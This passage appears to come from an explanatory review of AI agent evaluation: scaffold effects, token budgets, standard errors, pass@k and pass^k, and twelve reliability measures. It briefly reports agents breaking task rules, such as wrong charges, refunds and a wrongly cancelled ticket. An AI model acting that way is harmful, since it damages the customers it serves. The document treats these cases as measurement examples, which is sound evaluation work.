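They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. A shared evaluation harness recorded the cost of each run. It also spread the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. Most benchmarks had a scaffold designed for them. On three benchmarks, they also tried a "generalist" scaffold, which used the same general-purpose tools and prompts for all three.

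The specialised scaffolds usually beat the generalist one. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons.

The best scaffold also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one scaffold would have favoured one company's models.

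On the same benchmark, GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, although their scores were only about two points apart. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the cost difference to the scaffold. But the two systems also use different models with different prices, so the comparison doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

### Cost against accuracy

A cost-accuracy frontier shows the best accuracy available at each price. Suppose the airline has tested five agents:

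| Agent | Cost per 100 tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 40% |
| B | $30 | 50% |
| C | $40 | 48% |
| D | $60 | 52% |
| E | $100 | 60% |

Agent C is off the frontier because B is both cheaper and more accurate. No single agent is both cheaper and more accurate than D, but a mixture of B and E is. If the airline sends a random three-sevenths of its tasks to E and the rest to B, it pays $60 per 100 tasks and succeeds in about 54 per cent of them. Kapoor and colleagues allow such mixtures, so by their definition the frontier consists of A, B and E.

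On average, fewer than a third of the models tested were on the frontier for a given benchmark. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, was on it for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven of the nine, mainly because it was extremely cheap. A cheap agent that fails most of its tasks can also be on the frontier, so being on it doesn't mean an agent is worth using.

The result also depends on whether resource use is measured in dollars or tokens. When the team counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks. Prices can change quickly (the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80 per cent after its release), so a report that gives only dollars soon goes out of date.

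### When more reasoning doesn't help

Kapoor and colleagues also varied how much some models reasoned before acting. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. These 21 cases include ties, although the paper's abstract describes the result as reasoning "reducing accuracy" in most runs. Many of the differences may be due to chance, because several benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer, so one task changes accuracy by at least two percentage points. The "high" setting for Claude models was only 4,096 tokens, which is small by current standards.

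The pattern still appears with newer models. OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 long computer tasks. Snorkel AI, a company that publishes benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5 as scoring 33.0 per cent on it with medium reasoning effort, 36.9 with high, 33.3 with extra-high and 44.3 with the maximum. The drop from high to extra-high is about four tasks, so it may also be due to chance. Even so, a tester who tried only those two settings would have concluded that more reasoning doesn't help.

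### How a new scaffold solved a benchmark

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard now lists 26,597 runs, but its team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The leaderboard's best scores therefore come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to what agents can do today. Its results for CORE-Bench Hard are still among the clearest evidence of how much a scaffold can affect a score.

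In late 2025, the team tested Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did far better. The leaderboard's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* give most of the figures for this comparison:

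| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($332) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% ($169) | 77.8% ($87) |

Switching the scaffold from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the number of tasks Opus 4.5 solved from 19 of 45 (42.2 per cent) to 35, at about half the cost. Opus 4.1 scored higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent but much lower with Claude Code. The team then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised Opus 4.5's score to 95.5 per cent, and declared the benchmark solved. If those errors also affected the CORE-Agent runs, part of the gap between 42.2 and 95.5 per cent is due to grading rather than the scaffold.

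### The size of the effect elsewhere

The effect of the scaffold varies widely between studies, many of which call it the "harness". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9 per cent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models on office work, each with five scaffolds under two set-ups. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was typically 8.6 points and at most 15.4.

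Other studies found much smaller scaffold effects. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, each scaffold moved the average score by less than one point, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to the scaffold, with a gap of 5.3 points. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, did better than METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with the two models it tested.

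Chance explains some of these differences, because the best and worst of five scores will differ even if the scaffolds are equally good. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks by 27 points. But the test used only 15 tasks, each run once, and chance alone could move a score by about 13 points.

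The best scaffold for one model may not be the best for another. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds using four models on scientific work, and neither scaffold was better for all four. Because the effect of a scaffold differs between models, the choice of scaffold can change how they rank.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data to estimate how reliable its rankings are. They measured the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. This share was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, for rankings of the models themselves.

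More tasks would barely help. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark would be

*R* = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₛ / *n*),

where *V*ₘ is the variance of the lasting differences between models, *V*ₘₛ is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and *n* is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 and four give 0.8. In the leaderboard's data, endless tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10.

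### Performance as a function of tokens

Testers usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for a wide range of limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of performance against tokens instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

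Agents needed a limit of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8 per cent of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On two programming benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.

The effect on time horizons is larger. An 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed 80 per cent of the time. AISI's estimates for its cybersecurity tasks were:

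| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Best current models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

A small budget has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 of AISI's tasks and 211 programming tasks from METR, the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

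The token limit also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If time horizons doubled every eight months at the lower limit, they would double about every five months at the higher one.

AISI's post reports that the gaps between newer and older models widen with the budget, but it gives no example of two models switching rank. A ranking can still reverse if one model stops improving early and another doesn't. For example, if model X rises from 50 per cent at 2.5 million tokens to 52 per cent at 50 million, while model Y rises from 45 to 65 per cent, X leads at the lower budget but Y leads at the higher one.

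Results for current models come close to such a reversal. On one measure from a code-quality benchmark with 196 checkpoints, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 31.6 per cent with extra-high reasoning effort and 29.1 per cent with medium effort. Claude Opus 5.5 with medium effort falls between the two at 29.6 per cent, one checkpoint ahead of GPT-6 Astra at the same effort. It costs $0.99 per checkpoint, compared with $3.87 for GPT-6 Astra with extra-high effort and $1.33 with medium effort.

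### Where more tokens help

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the AISI experiments in detail. The main tests covered six models and five benchmarks, with five runs per task under each condition and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Budgets above those testers normally use raised scores by about 12 points on both FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). The FrontierMath estimate is based on only 12 problems.

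The gain from a higher token limit was only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the most generous published tests already allow about 16 million tokens, and 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench, where they allow about 7 million. It was also 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice. Current limits are therefore too low for some benchmarks but not for all.

Studies also report different results on where performance levels off. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 per cent when the token budget rises from 10 million to 100 million, with no plateau. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau for models from every period it examined. The findings are compatible, because a plateau may lie beyond the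 largest budget that AISI tested, and the budget at which it appears differs between tasks and models.

The curves in McFadyen and colleagues' study can't fall, because a run counts as solved as soon as any of its submissions is correct, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Their results don't contradict Kapoor and colleagues' finding that more reasoning sometimes fails to help, because extra tokens can help an agent find a correct answer without helping it recognise that the answer is correct.

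### Trying until something passes

In a generate-and-check system, a model proposes solutions until a checker accepts one. Suppose each proposal is valid with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the checker makes no mistakes. The first proposal always has to be made, and with probability 1 − *q* the process starts again, so the expected number of proposals is

*E* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*q*.

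At *q* = 0.2, the system needs five proposals on average, which cost 50 cents at ten cents each. If only one proposal in a million is valid, it needs a million on average, which cost $100,000.

An average success rate can overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on every task will eventually solve them all, but one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest has the same average and will never solve more than half.

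Proposals from one model are also rarely independent. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run but stopped a run when the model kept giving equivalent answers. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-bench Pro, 92 to 100 per cent of unsolved runs ended this way rather than by running out of tokens.

It may help to start afresh rather than continue a run. The same researchers compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the long run succeeded 42 per cent of the time, while at least one of the ten shorter runs succeeded 61 per cent of the time. On SWE-bench Pro the figures were 67 and 70 per cent, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs. The higher figures are useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten runs succeeded.

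A checker can tell the model after each submission whether it was correct. McFadyen and colleagues tested repeated submissions with and without this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 points without it. On the other three benchmarks, the feedback made no statistically significant difference.

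Checker errors matter most when valid proposals are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every valid proposal and 5 per cent of invalid ones. If 20 per cent of proposals are valid (*q* = 0.2), about 83 per cent of the accepted proposals are valid. If one proposal in a million is valid, only about one in 50,000 accepted proposals is valid.

### Who deserves the credit

The three-block problem described earlier shows how much a checker can do without a planner. With three blocks, there are 18 possible actions and 18⁴ = 104,976 sequences of four actions, two of which reach the goal. A program that writes four actions at random, with no information about how blocks work, would find a valid plan after about 52,000 attempts on average. A fast validator could check that many in little time.

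There are more than 10²⁵ possible sequences of 20 actions, so random guessing no longer works for plans of that length. If a language model produces a valid one within a few attempts, most of the success is due to the model, because valid plans are far more common among its proposals than among random sequences. The checker's contribution is the difference between the whole system's success rate and the model's success rate on its first attempt.

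In LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, external verifiers check the model's plans and return criticism so that the model can try again. The verifiers alone guarantee that accepted plans are valid, but the system's speed depends largely on the quality of the model's proposals. In other systems, the model translates a request into PDDL and a classical planner searches for the plan, so success shows only that the model can translate.

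To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, testers can report the model's first-attempt success rate, the whole system's success rate, and the result when a simple program replaces the model. They should also say whether the checker that gives the agent feedback would exist in real use. Programmers can run tests, and an airline could check a proposed rebooking against its rules before changing anything. But feedback from a benchmark's own grader gives the agent information it wouldn't have in real use, since an airline's agent can't cancel a ticket just to find out whether that was the right answer.

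### One common scaffold or each model's best?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue that researchers who compare models should use the same scaffold and environment for all of them. They compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers keep the air constant so that only the shape of the wing varies. They would still leave developers of commercial agents free to design their own scaffolds.

Using one scaffold for every model ensures that they all face the same conditions, but the scaffold may still suit one model better than another. With CORE-Agent as the common scaffold, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 appeared weaker than its predecessor.

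The alternative is to test each model with the best scaffold available. Elicitation means choosing prompts, tools and a budget so that a model shows what it can do. It is especially important to do this well for dangerous abilities, since underestimating them could lead a developer to release a model without adequate safeguards. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple scaffold.

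But the best scaffold is hard to identify fairly. A developer may spend much longer tuning a scaffold for its own model than for a competitor's. And if someone tries several scaffolds on the test tasks and reports the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck. *Harness-Bench* (2026) avoids this second problem by choosing a scaffold for each model on some tasks and measuring the result on others.

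The choice of scaffold and budget should depend on the claim. An airline that wants to deploy an agent should test the exact model and scaffold it would use, with the budget it would pay for. Someone estimating the most a model could do should use the strongest scaffold and a large budget, and treat the result as a lower bound. To compare models in general, testers should choose several scaffolds, run every model with each one, and publish all the results.

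Using several scaffolds costs more, but testers could save money by running fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a balanced selection of tasks from the leaderboard's nine benchmarks would rank the models about as reliably as the full set, for about $19,000 instead of more than $47,000. If a reliability of about 0.71 is enough, testers could run 14 tasks from each benchmark for about $8,000. Some of the savings could pay for additional scaffolds, which would improve a ranking of models more than extra tasks of the same kind would.

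## How certain is a score, and how dependable is the agent?

Suppose the airline has settled on a model, a scaffold and a budget. It runs the agent once on each of 100 service-desk tasks, and 70 runs succeed. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a different score, and so might a second run on the same tasks. Statistical methods can estimate how large these differences are likely to be. But even with a precise success rate, the airline wouldn't know whether the agent will handle the same request equally well every time.

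### The standard error of a success rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that its designers could have written. Suppose the agent succeeds on a share *p* of that larger set, and each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. A score then differs from *p* by 1 − *p* with probability *p*, and by *p* with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, the average squared difference, is

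*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 70 per cent on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the airline knows the success rate to within about 9 points. With only 50 tasks, as in τ-bench's airline set, the margin would be about 13 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

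The formula fails when nearly all runs have the same result. An agent that passes all 20 tasks in a small test gets a standard error of zero, although it could still fail the next task.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

A score varies because some tasks are harder than others and because an agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources. With *n* tasks and *K* runs per task, the variance of the average score is

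(*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*,

where *B* is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks, and *W* is the average variance between runs at the same task. Extra runs reduce only the second term, whereas extra tasks reduce both.

Miller works through a case in which the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. The margins would be:

| Tasks | Runs per task | 95% margin, in points |
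|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | ±9.8 |
| 100 | 4 | ±6.9 |
| 100 | unlimited | ±5.7 |
| 400 | 1 | ±4.9 |

Running the agent once on each of 400 tasks gives a better estimate than any number of runs on 100 tasks, because the airline's future customers will make other requests. Enough runs on the 100 tasks would show only how well the agent does on those tasks. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, extra runs also can't correct a set of tasks that misrepresents real use.

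Testers shouldn't treat ten runs at each of 100 tasks as 1,000 independent results. Doing so would give a 70 per cent score a margin of error of less than 3 points, which is far too narrow.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token). Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A reported gain of two or three points from single runs may therefore be luck.

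Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the randomness, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a model's output. In one case, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

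A lower temperature can also change the ability being tested. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of the tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4 per cent at temperature 0. Miller advises testers not to adjust the temperature just to make scores less noisy.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, testers need about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures account only for randomness between runs, so they apply to improvements on the benchmark's 500 tasks, not to bug-fixing in general.

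### Related tasks

The standard error formula also assumes that tasks are independent. Suppose the airline's 100 tasks consist of 20 customer stories in five versions each. If the agent always passes or fails all five versions of a story, the airline has only 20 independent results, and its margin is 20 points instead of 9. If the results within a story have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 3 times as large as for independent tasks (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3), and the margin is about 16 points.

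Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between questions in the same group. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

SWE-bench tasks also come in groups, because many concern the same software project. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculates the SWE-bench Verified scores with equal weight for each project. One leading agent scores 78.0 per cent on this basis, with an interval from 69.4 to 84.6, about twice as wide as the simple formula would give. The gap between agents changes by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs in the top ten. The order of the leading agents therefore depends partly on how many tasks come from each project.

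### Comparing two agents

Suppose agent A solves 70 of the airline's 100 tasks and agent B solves 60. If testers treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²) and the margin of error is about 13 points, so the 10-point lead could easily be due to chance.

A paired comparison instead looks at both agents' results on each task:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
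|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 57 | 13 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 27 |

The 84 tasks with equal results don't favour either agent. On the other 16, the difference is +1 or −1, so the variance of the differences is 0.16 − 0.10² = 0.15. The standard error is √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points, and the margin of error is about 8 points. From the same data, we can now conclude that A is probably better, with a lead of between 2 and 18 points.

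Pairing helps because both agents tend to find the same tasks hard. If A had solved 30 tasks that B failed, and B had solved 20 that A failed, the margin of error would have been about 14 points, no smaller than without pairing.

Extra runs are more useful in a paired comparison than in estimating a single score. Pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty between tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many benchmarks that the remaining variation is often mostly randomness between runs. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, two models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant with one run and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

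Before a comparison, testers can estimate how many tasks they need. Miller's formula, for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of size *δ*, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* + *W*_A/*K*_A + *W*_B/*K*_B)/*δ*².

*D* is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' success probabilities. If each agent's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the correlation between the two agents is 0.5, *D* is 1/12. (Miller's paper gives 1/9, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 3,600 tasks with one run each, or about 1,000 with ten runs each, which is far more than most agent benchmarks have.

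None of these margins includes errors that affect every run in the same way, such as a grader that is too generous. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that up to one verdict in six changed when the same language model graded the same work again, but this had almost no effect on the variation in scores. Switching to a grader from another company left the agents' ranking unchanged but raised their scores by about 11.5 points. An airline that requires a score of 80 per cent could therefore approve or reject the same agent depending on the grader.

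### Success at least once and success every time

Two agents, one variable and one fixed, could each succeed in 60 per cent of their runs. The variable agent has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task, while the fixed agent always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the others.

Two measures distinguish them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If the success probability on a task is *p* and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. Testers calculate these for each task and then average over the tasks. Over eight runs, the results are:

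| | One run | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable agent | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁸ = 99.9% | 0.6⁸ = 1.7% |
| Fixed agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In practice, testers have to estimate the measures from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k in τ-bench, use

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 6 of 10 runs succeed, 15 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 33 per cent. Squaring the observed 60 per cent would give 36 per cent, which is too high on average. To estimate pass^k for large *k*, testers need many runs. The business benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has 507 tasks and allows 20 runs at each.

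Real agents fall between the variable and the fixed agent. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 with one scaffold solved 63.5 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on average. Its pass@5 was 76.2 per cent and its pass^5 was 49.1 per cent. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, these figures would have been about 99 and 10 per cent. Most of its successes therefore came from tasks it solved dependably, but its results varied from run to run on roughly a quarter of the benchmark.

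Pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a correct result and failed attempts do little harm, such as writing code that has good tests. Pass^k suits work that must succeed every time, such as customer service. The average success rate is the right measure of how often a single attempt will succeed.

Pass^k measures success over repeated attempts at the same task, not over a series of different tasks. If eight customers bring eight unrelated problems, both imaginary agents have a 1.7 per cent chance of helping all of them. The fixed agent is still easier to use, because the airline can learn which requests it fails and send those to staff.

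Both estimates also require each run to start from the same state. Wang and colleagues, in their study of long-running agents, note that this isn't possible if earlier attempts change something outside the agent. For example, once an airline's agent has wrongly cancelled a ticket, a second attempt can't start from the original booking.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of dependability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They propose twelve measures in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

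| Group | Measure | How the researchers calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Stability of costs, time and other resource use between runs |
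| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | The chance that the agent was more confident in a successful run than in a failed one |
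| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

Outcome consistency is 0.04 for the variable agent, since (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, and 1 for the fixed agent. These values use the true success probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task only five times, and with so few runs, chance would raise the variable agent's score to about 0.23 on average. A fair comparison therefore requires the same number of runs for each agent.

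An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between successes and failures. An agent that claims 70 per cent confidence after every task and succeeds 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the failures. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, it is 0.79 for this agent and 0.97 for one with the same success rate that claims 95 per cent after successes and 30 per cent after failures.

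The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations).

An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1 per cent of its tasks still scores 0.99, and averaging that with other measures would make the problem even harder to notice. They therefore recommend treating safety as a separate requirement.

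### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They also reworded each task five times, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

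In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 per cent, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Agents improved more on some measures than on others. Most coped well with failing tools, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. On GAIA, newer models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

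Comparing accuracy with reliability requires care because the two scales work differently. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, which is one reason even the weakest agent scored 0.69 for reliability. From the lowest to the highest reliability score, the shortfall from 1 fell by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. The failure rate fell even more, from 83 to 20 per cent.

Much of the improvement may also reflect accuracy. Predictability varied most between agents, from 0.43 to 0.84, and the Brier score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claims 90 per cent confidence scores 0.33 if it succeeds 17 per cent of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, although its self-assessment is equally uninformative either way. Consistency, which depends less on accuracy, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.84. This supports the researchers' view that better models aren't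 automatically more dependable.

The study is also limited because it used one scaffold per benchmark and had a language model judge the safety violations. An early version mistakenly gave every task with mixed results an outcome consistency of 0. The final version corrects this, so its consistency scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

### Two objections to measuring reliability separately

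Succeeding in different ways is not necessarily a fault. An agent that sometimes rebooks the traveller and sometimes upgrades the ticket may cope better when one of these options is unavailable.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the value of consistency depends on the use. Variety is the purpose of brainstorming, whereas a company that has to audit an agent's decisions may want it to follow the same steps each time. They say that users can change the weights or leave out the measures of routes. This is a good answer for an airline choosing its own criteria, but those measures still make up one ninth of the weight in the published overall score. The same objection does not apply to outcome consistency, because it counts only whether the runs succeed.

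Another objection is that reliability will need no separate attention once agents are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, a shorter account of the project, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They also acknowledge that reliability can improve quickly even if accuracy improves faster.

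### When a benchmark can no longer rank the best agents

Near the top of a benchmark, the gaps between agents are often too small to measure. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored published results from eight benchmarks in November 2026. They sorted agents into tiers, starting a new tier only when an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified formed a single tier, as did the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. OSWorld-Verified had two tiers.

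On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten scores spanned only 3.6 points, and neighbours typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. Errors in the tests were also larger than the gaps between neighbours, since the share of passing patches that Yu and colleagues' stricter tests rejected varied between agents by about 2 points.

Correcting these errors reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs among the top 30 agents. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The correction did help at a coarser level, reducing the leading tier from 23 agents to 5.

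The top agents also solve mostly the same tasks. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), they all solve 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail another 51, so only the remaining 164 can distinguish them.

Pass/fail grading also loses information, because it gives the same score to a barely acceptable result and an excellent one. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests with numerical scores, which separate the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs by whether they matched the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant.

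Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's level separated the newest models into two tiers, but 89 per cent of the models released before 2026 scored zero, so the score couldn't distinguish between them. Giving partial credit up to the human's level didn't separate the leading models, because they had already passed that level.

Dong and colleagues instead propose a graded score with room above the reference result:

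*s* = log(*J*/*J*_base) / log(*J*_ref/*J*_base),

where *J* is the agent's result, *J*_base a weak baseline and *J*_ref a strong reference. They limit *s* to between 0 and 3, and a run that fails the basic validity check gets 0. Suppose an expert makes a database query 4 times as fast. An agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. On ALE-Bench, this score restored the three tiers.

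The researchers also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity, such as running time, then reduce it to a pass or fail. Three of the four models tied on pass/fail. On one task, all runs by these three models passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. Each model ran each task only three times, so the results are better evidence of differences on individual tasks than of an overall ranking.

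Graded scores helped mainly where agents already routinely exceeded the pass mark. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, pass/fail grading separated agents into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into only three. Many tasks also have no suitable quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found a suitable quantity in 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, but in none of the tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench.

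Partial credit from a detailed marking scheme may help with some of these tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses such a scheme for software changes in unfamiliar code, and seven current models fall into four tiers. Four of the seven score within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, but span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and scaffolds, so the scoring may explain only part of the difference.

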